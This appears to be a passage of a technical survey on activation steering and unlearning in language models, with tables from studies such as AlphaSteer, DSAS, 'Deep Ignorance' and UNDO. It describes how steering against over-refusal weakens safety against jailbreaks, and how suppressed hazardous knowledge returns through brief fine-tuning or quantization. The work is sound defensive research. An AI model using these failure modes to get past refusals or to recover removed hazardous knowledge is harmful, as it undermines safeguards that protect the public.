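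If a filter uses a smooth approximation of a classifier, and the approximation's score is never off by more than η, then enforcing a clearance of ε on the approximation guarantees a clearance of at least ε − η on the original classifier. This accounts for the approximation's error, but not for the original classifier's mistakes about what is toxic.

The researchers simulated a model with two tokens and one attention head, using the values above and a toxicity threshold of 0.5. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.340, against 0.080 for an ordinary barrier filter. Neither filter let a run cross the threshold, but 1.3% of runs breached the required clearance. The proof rules out such breaches under continuous control, and the researchers suggest that updating the correction only at intervals may have caused them. The larger margin took 56 times as much control effort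 (24.2 against 0.43), so even the smallest correction that meets a stricter condition can be large.

Disturbing the correction weakened both filters. With an adversarial disturbance of up to 0.10, 55% of runs crossed the threshold under the ordinary filter and 18% under the new one. At 0.20, the figures were 78% and 65%. The paper makes no claim about deployed language models, which have discrete layers and sample their tokens at random.

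## Experiments on the side effects of steering

To measure side effects, researchers steer a model towards one behaviour and then test its fluency, general abilities and refusals of harmful requests. These tests are needed because a proof that an edit is the smallest possible doesn't establish how it will affect the rest of the model's behaviour. A model usually keeps more of its abilities when it is steered less often. But tests of ability can miss a loss of safety, which sometimes appears only under attacks that the designers didn't use to tune the edit.

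### A weighted measure of damage

Nguyen and colleagues define collateral damage as unintended change along directions other than the target. Let f be the direction of some other feature. Moving an activation from h to x changes its alignment with f by f·(x − h). The average square of this change over all other features is

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h),

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody can list all the features of a language model, so the researchers replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text, which gives heavily used directions more weight.

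COAST scales the activation h and the target direction d to length 1. It then looks for the new activation x that minimises the damage subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = α, where α is the required alignment with the target. In three dimensions, the points that meet both conditions form a circle of latitude on a globe with d at the pole. COAST starts at the point on this circle nearest to h and moves along the circle in steps that reduce the damage. Finally, it restores the activation's original length. The paper proves that continuous movement would reach the best point, which the actual steps only approximate.

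Suppose d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), α = 0.6 and Σ = diag(1, 4, 1). The nearest allowed point is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), with a damage of 0.443. The allowed point with the least damage is about (0.6, 0.55, 0.58), with a damage of 0.418. The reduction is small because the alignment condition fixes the movement towards the target, which contributes 0.36 to both totals.

The researchers steered four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, towards a behaviour that safety training discourages. They tested general ability on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. On Gemma-2-9B, adding a fixed vector produced the behaviour 30% to 40% of the time but cut benchmark performance by 10% to 20%. Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane, preserved performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time. At equal success rates, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with vector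 addition.

Most of this advantage doesn't come from the weighting. Slerp, a simpler method, stops at COAST's starting point, so it treats all directions alike. Averaged over steering strengths, COAST's success rate ranged from 0.7 points below Slerp's to 2.1 points above it, depending on the model. Their accuracies differed by at most about 0.3 points.

The correlation between damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9, but it has a similar limitation. Each data point was vector addition or COAST at one strength. Stronger steering increases both the weighted and the unweighted distance, so the unweighted distance might have predicted accuracy almost as well.

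### Angle and length

COAST and Slerp both keep an activation's length constant. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether this is wise on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They steered truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity at one layer of each model, and wrote the edited activation as

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v).

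Here r is the original length and s is the concept's direction. The unit vector v points along the part of the activation perpendicular to s. The number γ sets the alignment with the concept, and β sets the new length as a multiple of r.

Probes given only an activation's direction detected the concepts about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only its length did little better than chance. This suggests that changing the length does no harm but has no benefit, so an edit may as well leave it fixed.

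The steering experiments contradict the second conclusion. Raising the length β from 1 to 1.2 at alignment γ = 0.7 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the scores for the intended behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 points. The largest length tested gave the lowest perplexity in every run at that alignment, so the best length may be larger than any tested.

If an activation of length 1 is at right angles to s, rotating it to γ = 0.7 without changing its length leaves only 0.71 of the original component along v, which holds everything else the activation represents. Adding 0.98s gives the same direction and leaves that component intact, but increases the total length to 1.40. The rotation moves the activation a Euclidean distance of 0.76, and the addition moves it 0.98. Although the rotation is the smaller change, Aparin and Gaintseva found that at high alignment rotation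 raised perplexity much more than addition did and often lowered MMLU scores more.

They suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has less room for other information. But a fixed length isn't always harmful, since restoring the original length made little difference when they added one fixed vector to every token. The harm appeared when a method forced every token to the same high alignment. Their result doesn't conflict with COAST's advantage over vector addition, because Nguyen and colleagues added a fixed vector, while the more stable additions here had a strength fitted to each token.

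### Steering only on some inputs

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model past its refusals. Adding a refusal vector to every activation blocks nearly all jailbreaks, but the model then refuses many harmless requests too. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh.

The matrix Δ is chosen so that Δh, the change to activation h, is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. The first condition is handled by null-space projection, which AlphaEdit applies to weights. The second is fitted by least squares, with a penalty on large matrices. As in AlphaEdit, the null space is approximate, so harmless activations still move slightly.

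Suppose harmless activations lie along (1, 0) and a typical harmful one is (1, 1). A matrix that maps each activation to r times its second entry meets both conditions. Steering with it leaves (2, 0) unchanged and adds all of r to (1, 1). But a disguised harmful request at (1, 0.2) receives only a fifth of r, which may be too little to cause a refusal.

The experiments tested seven kinds of jailbreak on three models. The table gives the average percentage of attacks blocked and a utility score, which averages results on general instructions, two sets of maths problems and harmless questions that look unsafe. CAST, a rival method, adds a refusal vector only when an activation is similar enough to those of known harmful prompts.

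| Model | Measure | Original | Vector on every input | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks blocked | 48.0 | 100 | 80.6 | 91.9 |
| | Utility | 67.1 | 29.1 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attacks blocked | 20.6 | 100 | 67.3 | 97.3 |
| | Utility | 77.6 | 19.7 | 30.1 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Attacks blocked | 24.7 | 99.4 | 73.0 | 98.2 |
| | Utility | 63.8 | 2.4 | 25.3 | 62.4 |

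AlphaSteer blocked almost as many attacks as the uniform vector and reduced utility by at most 1.7 points. CAST scored zero on both sets of maths problems with all three models. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to its threshold rule, which misclassified maths questions as harmful. Intervening on fewer inputs therefore helps only if the rule selects the right ones. On Llama, AlphaSteer blocked only 63% of attacks that used ciphers.

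### Steering only some tokens

A method can also select individual tokens within a text. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, train a linear classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour. Let v be its direction, scaled to length 1, ρ = h·v a token's score, and m the score at which the classifier rates both behaviours equally likely. Tokens with ρ ≥ m stay unchanged. For the others, the researchers compare two corrections:

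- steer-to-target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v, where s is a fixed target score;
- steer-to-mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v, where α sets the strength.

The half-space projection would add (m − ρ)v, which is the mirror formula with α = ½. With α = 1, the formula reflects the activation across the boundary. The honesty experiments used α = 4, which makes each correction eight times as long as the projection's. These methods intervene on fewer tokens, but they don't make the smallest correction to each one.

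In the main tests, a malicious system prompt told the model either to conceal a failure it had caused or to be dismissive towards distressed users. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering.

| Steering | Honesty | MMLU under honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU under compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
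| None | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Same vector on every token | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Steer-to-target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Steer-to-mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

With a good system prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion. Steer-to-mirror preserved the most knowledge but restored the least honesty and compassion. Under honesty steering, steer-to-target lost even more knowledge than the uniform vector did. On Llama, tokens from neutral text often fell below the honesty threshold, and steer-to-target moved each one all the way to its distant target. Steer-to-mirror moves a token in proportion to its distance from the threshold, so a token just below the threshold barely changes.

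On Qwen3.6-27B, steer-to-target preserved the model's abilities under honesty steering as well, but both selective methods restored less honesty than the uniform vector, scoring 66 and 54 against 80. Selecting tokens more crudely reduced honesty more. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that Llama generated, and not the prompt, honesty reached only 38 to 42 with all three methods.

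Over ten turns of compassion steering, the uniform vector also made Llama's answers less coherent and more repetitive. The share of repeated four-token sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%. Steer-to-mirror kept this share stable. Neither selective method slowed generation measurably.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which made 40.7% of its answers to other questions misaligned. Selective steering with the honesty vector from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%, above the original model's 56.3%. But the share of misaligned answers fell only to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so steering corrected dishonesty more completely than it corrected misalignment overall.

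### Scaling strength to context

A threshold treats a token just below it very differently from one just above. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gradual scale instead. Their method, DSAS, can modify any steering function T:

t′ = (1 − g)t + gT(t),

where t is a token's activation and g is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the activation comes from undesired text. If T adds a vector of length 2 and g is 0.1, the activation moves by 0.2.

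The classifier needs very little data. The toxicity experiment used 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones, with another 32 to define the desired behaviour. The methods were compared on three models, and each method could raise perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lower MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The table gives the toxicity scores within these limits, as percentages. LinEAS is a steering method that rescales and shifts each entry of an activation.

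| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Vector addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Vector addition with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

At the same overall strength, DSAS left the text slightly more toxic than uniform steering did, because it weakened some useful corrections. But it also did less damage, so the researchers could raise the strength until the total damage reached the limit again. The higher strength brought toxicity below the level for uniform steering.

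AlphaSteer's weaker results here are compatible with its success against jailbreaks. Its matrix's parameter count grows with the square of the activation dimension, and Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that such a matrix easily overfits a small training set. AlphaSteer's main advantage was also in causing refusals, a different task from reducing toxicity.

DSAS requires an extra set of neutral examples, and it works well only if a linear classifier can separate them from the undesired ones. If the classifier learns nothing, g stays near ½ and the method becomes uniform steering at about half strength. In an image generator, DSAS blurred pictures from prompts about bananas and left most other pictures alone, but it usually couldn't confine the blur to the banana.

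### Safety on unfamiliar inputs

Perplexity and MMLU scores measure fluency and knowledge, but a steered model can keep both and still become easier to misuse. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) therefore test whether steering changes only the intended property, which they call specificity. Steering has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity if it preserves a closely related behaviour that should stay the same, and robust specificity if it preserves that behaviour on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs.

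The main case is over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these requests without making it answer harmful ones. The experiments cover five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The steering strength was chosen by comparing the models' answers to borderline harmless requests with their answers to plainly harmful requests that contained no jailbreaks.

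Partial orthogonalisation includes an explicit safeguard. It computes one direction for false refusals and another for justified refusals, and removes from the first any component along the second. It then removes the resulting direction from the model's activations. The table gives percentages before and after this edit. The safety scores come from a classifier that rates how harmful the answers are, and higher scores mean safer answers.

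| Model | Borderline harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 93 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 91 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 96 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 72 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

On all four models, the edit looked successful in the first two columns of results, but safety on jailbreaks, in the last column, worsened. The other four methods also weakened safety on jailbreaks in every model, even after Goyal and Daumé added examples of justified refusals to the training data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five methods lowered the jailbreak score by 19 to 30 points. The models mostly kept their general abilities, although one method cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%.

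The activations suggest that this happens because a jailbreak prefix moves a harmful request towards the region where the model represents harmless ones. The steering vector makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region, including the disguised one. Making two directions orthogonal doesn't help if the harmful activation is no longer where the designer measured it. The same overlap could defeat a method that steers only harmful-looking inputs, as in the AlphaSteer example above. Goyal and Daumé note that designers could tune a vector on jailbreaks, but warn that the protection may not extend to new attacks.

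The problem also occurs outside refusals. In a second case, Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models became more faithful to relevant documents and could still answer from memory when given no document, but irrelevant or misleading documents also influenced them more.

### Removing the component that weakens safety

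A steering vector can weaken refusals even when it is meant for an unrelated purpose. Li and Kasneci (2026) studied vectors for three traits: corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They investigated whether editing the vector itself can restore safety. Their paper, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML under the title *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*.

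An obvious repair is to find the model's known refusal direction and remove it from the steering vector by directional ablation. This helped only a little, probably because several directions contribute to refusals. Li and Kasneci instead learn which direction b to remove:

v′ = v − (b·v)b,

where v is the original vector and b has length 1. They choose b to make refusal words as likely as possible on harmful prompts, subject to two constraints. The output on prompts about the trait must stay close to what the original vector produces, as measured by KL divergence, and refusals of harmless prompts must not increase. They adjust the weight of each constraint during training with the same kind of multiplier that Entesari and colleagues use for unlearning. Because the problem isn't convex, the method guarantees neither the best solution nor exact compliance with the constraints.

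The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the three traits and seven attack scenarios, with the worst single case in brackets.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 (43.5) | 35.0 (63.5) | 33.6 (61.4) | 15.7 (29.5) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 (20.6) | 26.8 (59.5) | 18.8 (35.9) | 7.5 (20.3) |
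| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 (4.7) | 12.5 (51.2) | 10.8 (51.4) | 2.3 (8.3) |

The repaired vectors had, on average, 88% to 113% of the original effect on the traits, depending on the model. On borderline harmless prompts, the refusal rate was at most 3.2 points higher than the unsteered model's. The training used three fixed jailbreak templates, but the protection also held against three kinds of attack not used in training, which partly addresses Goyal and Daumé's concern about new attacks.

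Removing a single direction is a loose restriction because b is free, so the formula can turn v to any direction less than 90° away from it. The results show that a vector near v has a similar effect on the trait and harms safety much less, which is what a developer needs. They are weaker evidence that one distinct component of v causes the harm, though the success against new attacks supports that reading.

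The constraints were essential. On Llama with the corrigibility vector, dropping the limit on false refusals raised refusals of harmless prompts by 13.2 points over the unsteered model. Dropping the limit on changes to the trait reversed the intended effect, and dropping both limits raised false refusals by 50.4 points. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one blocked slightly more attacks but more than halved the effect on the trait.

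Li and Kasneci steered traits that don't require a model to answer more requests. Goyal and Daumé's vectors are meant to reduce refusals, so the part of a vector that weakens safety may also be the part that reduces refusals. A repair that works on a corrigibility vector may therefore fail on an over-refusal vector, or work only by bringing back the refusals the vector was meant to reduce.

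## Experiments on whether unlearned knowledge returns

Unlike steering, unlearning changes a model's weights, and researchers need experiments to find out whether it removes the knowledge from them. Since 2024, most of these experiments have found that small edits suppress knowledge without removing it. Brief further training restores it, sometimes even when the training text is unrelated to the forgotten subject. Knowledge takes longer to return if developers train a new model from random weights or keep the material out of the original training data. But relearning speed also depends on how a model's weights are arranged, so a model with none of the knowledge may still learn it quickly.

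### How a relearning test works

A relearning test briefly retrains the edited model on text from the forget set, a related subject or an unrelated one, then measures its forget-set score again. This retraining can teach new knowledge as well as uncover suppressed knowledge, and the final score doesn't separate the two. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues) found that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. Such a test can make it look as if the edit only suppressed knowledge, when the retraining taught the model the answers.

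The control has to be a model that never learned the material and receives the same extra training. Suppose an edited model's score on four-choice questions rises from 25% to 60% after the extra training. If the control rises to 58%, nearly all of the gain is new learning. If the control reaches only 30%, the edited model must have kept most of what it knew. Comparing the edited model with the original can't distinguish these cases, because it shows only that the score came back.

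The control, a retrained reference model, may also recover forgotten facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tests models that represent a network of linked facts by training them further on data that contains none of the forgotten facts. The retrained reference model still regained some of them, presumably because the remaining links make some missing facts easy to infer. Even this model would therefore have failed a test that allowed no recovery.

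A weak test, however, can miss knowledge that is still there. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the training algorithm and the data in its relearning tests. With one algorithm no model's score changed, and with another every model's general performance collapsed, so neither result is evidence about unlearning. Training on a mixture of forget-set and retain-set text brought back the most knowledge.

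Low recovery may also mean that unlearning has severely damaged the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested 11 edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Relearning raised accuracy by 27 points after RMU, which disrupts activations on forget-set text, and by 30 points after a variant of RMU. Versions whose behaviour on ordinary text had already collapsed regained little accuracy, which could be mistaken for resistance to relearning if nobody checked their general abilities.

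### Retraining on independent facts

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids most of the reteaching problem. They unlearned a set of unrelated facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any gain on the held-out facts must come from knowledge the model still had.

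Their definition of removal is strict. If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. The mutual information between the weights and the answer should be zero, so knowing one does not help predict the other.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Each run retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For facts from the original training data, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Most of the knowledge had survived, even allowing for lucky guesses, which inflate this ratio. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-choice questions, 88% of that would be about 53%, which is 79% of the way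 from the 25% expected by guessing to the original score.

The result was different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned. Two of the three methods kept the ratio below 35%, and guessing alone would give at least 25%. A control model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, which confirms that the facts were independent. Knowledge from brief fine-tuning may be shallower and easier to remove. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does with its fictitious authors, may overstate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining, the long initial training on general text.

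To check that the test could find hidden facts, the researchers also built a model that they knew still contained the birthdays, by teaching and unlearning them in different layers. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. They warn that the test could still miss facts if each one were hidden in a separate place in the model. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent parts.

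### Recovery without the forgotten material

Several later experiments restored unlearned knowledge using text that doesn't contain it. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), fine-tuning on harmless public information was enough. Shankar and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues in which as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability of a model edited with RMU. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model much biology or hacking, so this is strong evidence that the knowledge had been suppressed rather than removed, even without a control model that was never taught it.

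The papers differ on which harmless text best restores unlearned knowledge. *BLUR* found more recovery when the text overlapped more with the unlearned data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) instead attributes the recovery to syntax, with text that has the same sentence structure as the forgotten answers bringing them back. Both may be right, since documents about the same subject often share phrasing.

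*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* points out a limit of its own attack, which uses the same prompts before and after relearning. A filter that blocks those prompts would also block the recovered answers, as long as the attacker can't run the model without the filter.

Knowledge can even return without any training, through quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer possible values to save memory. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes an unlearned model that performed well at full precision, but whose retention of the forgotten knowledge went back up to about 89% after rounding. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the quantized model stores weights in steps of 0.1, both values become 0.5 and the edit disappears.

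Unlearning methods that protect general performance keep the edited weights close to the original ones, so rounding the weights, known as quantization, can erase the edit. Rounding supplies no facts, so it cannot have retaught the model the knowledge that returns. The knowledge can also return without an attacker, because developers routinely quantize models to make them cheaper to run.

### Single and repeated unlearning

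*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed studies of recovery. The researchers made Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, made Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn mathematics problems, and ran smaller experiments on other models. Their six main methods were gradient ascent, alone or with one of two retain penalties; negative preference optimization (NPO), with or without a KL penalty; and training on random labels. They then fine-tuned each model on no more data than the forget set contained.

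After one unlearning request with plain gradient ascent, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to between 58.2% and 65.4%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of training on the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy. When the model had been unlearned with random labels or with gradient ascent plus a KL penalty, accuracy returned to about 77%.

The recovery after the KL version is stronger evidence that unlearned knowledge returns, because that method had lowered accuracy to between 66.2% and 71.0%. Random labels had lowered it by at most 4.6 points, so a return to 77% is very weak evidence. The side effects also varied, and plain gradient ascent lowered retain-set accuracy by up to 16 points.

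Developers may also receive deletion requests one after another, so each edit starts from an already edited model. Xu and colleagues sort the results by two criteria. Forgetting is "catastrophic" if performance on the retain set also collapses, and "reversible" if relearning nearly restores the original performance on the forget set. These criteria give four regimes, and the ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

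The table shows Yi-6B's scores after 100 unlearning requests, and then after relearning on all the forgotten data. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Method | Learning rate for unlearning | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000003 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 |
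| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| NPO | 0.000005 | 51.0 → 82.7 | 52.3 → 65.5 |
| NPO | 0.00003 | 37.8 → 57.0 | 37.9 → 45.6 |

In the first two rows, the model looks ruined but relearning restores it completely, so the forgetting is catastrophic but reversible. In the third row, relearning no longer helps because unlearning has destroyed the model along with the knowledge. NPO at the higher rate falls between these two cases, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to set precise thresholds between the regimes.

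The paper gives NPO after six requests at the higher rate as an example of its reversible, non-catastrophic category. The damage was mild, but relearning didn't repair it. Forget accuracy was 71.6% before relearning and 71.2% after.

Several relearned models scored above the original model on the forget set. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may strengthen useful features. A simpler explanation is that these models had trained on the same material more than once.

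The study's main weakness is that it judges recovery against the original model, with no control model that never learned the material. When the relearning data is the forget set itself, some of the gain could be new learning. Still, general performance recovered completely, which shows that much of the model had survived its apparent collapse, since a brief fine-tuning run couldn't rebuild those abilities from nothing.

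### Changes inside the model

Xu and colleagues also compared models before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. They checked whether the direction in which a layer's activations vary most had rotated, and how far the average activation had moved. They used centred kernel alignment to compare a layer's activations as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Fisher information to estimate how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight.

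After a single unlearning request using gradient ascent, the scores for the main directions and for alignment stayed close to 1 in every layer. The edit changed the model's answers but barely changed the activations that lead to them. This can happen because a small change near the output is enough to shift the next-token probabilities greatly.

After repeated unlearning requests, measuring activations distinguished two models that both seemed useless judging by their accuracy. Gradient ascent left forget accuracy at 9.1% with the middle learning rate and near zero with the highest. But the average activation had moved about 12 times as far in the second model, 133 compared with 11.5 in the first. Relearning brought the first model back to within 1.4 of its original position, while the second stayed 105 away. The estimate for the second, badly damaged model is rough, with a 95% interval from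 60 to 206, but that interval doesn't overlap with the first model's.

A common privacy measure, membership inference, was misleading in the same experiment. It uses the probability a model gives to a text to guess whether the model trained on it. The score fell from 70.8 to 26.1 during the harshest unlearning run and rose to 74.5 after relearning, which looks like a full recovery of the forgotten data. But forget accuracy was still only 2.1%. Relearning had restored a difference in probability between texts the model had trained on and texts it hadn't, without restoring its ability to predict either.

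### An apparently irreversible case

None of the main experiments produced permanent, targeted forgetting. Xu and colleagues found a possible case only when they combined gradient ascent and a retain loss with WAGLE, which restricts the edit to the most influential weights. They applied 50 requests and then withheld the forget set during relearning.

| Relearning data | Forget accuracy: original → unlearned → relearned | Retain accuracy: original → unlearned → relearned |
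|---|---|---|
| Half of the retain set | 78.9 → 37.8 → 46.9 | 65.5 → 55.9 → 58.3 |
| Unrelated text | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 → 53.5 |

Most of the lost performance did not return, and tests with unrelated text on Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3-8B gave similar results. The researchers call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but in their other experiments, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Relearning on retain-set or unrelated text was consistently slower. An attacker who has some of the forgotten material might therefore still recover the rest.

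Accuracy on the retain set also fell, by 9.6 points in one run and 14.1 in the other, and relearning restored only about two points of it. Some of the apparent removal of knowledge could therefore be lasting damage to the model as a whole.

### Matching the ideal outputs

If small edits leave too much knowledge in the model, their targets may be wrong. Ren and colleagues define unlearning by how closely a model's outputs match those of the retrained reference, so a perfect match would be the ideal result. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this ideal directly.

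The researchers trained a language model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and chose Korean as the material to forget. They trained a second model, the oracle, only on the English half. They then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce another's output probabilities. One student started from the weights of the bilingual model and another from random weights. Both learned to match the oracle closely on English and Korean, with KL divergences that fell towards zero.

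All three models then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The student that began with the bilingual weights learned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the student that began with random weights learned it at about the same pace as the oracle. The same happened in arithmetic models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The order of the results was the same at every learning rate tested.

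Two models can therefore produce almost identical outputs and still differ in what they can easily learn. The comparison also includes the control that relearning tests need, but both models were tiny by current standards and the oracle's training data was perfectly clean.

In practice nobody has an oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning instead. They distilled it into a new model that started with random weights. The new model learned the wanted behaviour from the teacher's outputs but did not inherit the suppressed knowledge in the teacher's weights. It resisted relearning far better than its teacher, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

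The effect was weaker when unlearning had produced a poor teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones. A method that makes the model maximally uncertain on the forget set left the teacher with 80% and 1.3%, and students trained from that teacher resisted relearning better.

### Trading compute for resistance

Training a student from random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper compromise, which they call UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights θ and then repairs the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

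(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise of the kind developers use to start training, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains noise at 6% of the usual starting scale. With both at 1, nothing of the old model remains. The unlearned model then serves as the teacher until the damaged one reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks.

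The researchers score resistance to relearning on a scale where 0 means no better than ordinary unlearning and 1 means as good as retraining on filtered data. For example, suppose relearning brings an ordinary unlearned model to 80% accuracy and a model retrained on filtered data to 20%, a gap of 60 points. An UNDO model that reaches 35% is 45 points below the ordinary unlearned model, so it scores 45/60, or 0.75.

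Damaging the model more made it more resistant to relearning, but repairing it then took more compute. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 noticeably increased resistance. For arithmetic, meaningful gains in resistance began at about α = 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labeling every document.

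The results were weaker on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and tested it on WMDP with seven kinds of relearning. It slowed recovery in every configuration, but MMLU accuracy fell by 4.88% on average, and some competing methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. They did not test whether longer repair would close the gap.

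### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) went further and removed the material before training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one on the full data and others on versions without text about topics related to biological weapons.

The filter first checked each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, passed without further checks. A small classifier then read the rest and decided which to drop. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute that training took. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training set.

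Some WMDP biology questions can be answered without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test that doesn't show the options. The filtered models scored at chance on this second test and showed no visible loss of general ability.

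The relearning test, much larger than earlier ones, trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted relearning throughout. According to the paper, the best edits to finished models withstand less than a tenth as much training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an edit that redirects a model's activations on harmful text. McKinney and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid RMU in the same way.

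A filtered model never learned the material, apart from whatever the filter missed, so the main question is how long it would take to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues are modest about how much protection this delay gives, because anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands more, and the full test took only about 17 hours on two processors. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and evaluations cost over $200,000 to create, even though they contain only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

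Filtering also fails when an attacker supplies the facts in the prompt. Filtered models answered well when the researchers put a relevant passage before the question. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. The researchers also trained models on deliberately false documents to reinforce their ignorance. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores, possibly by teaching them tricks for the test.

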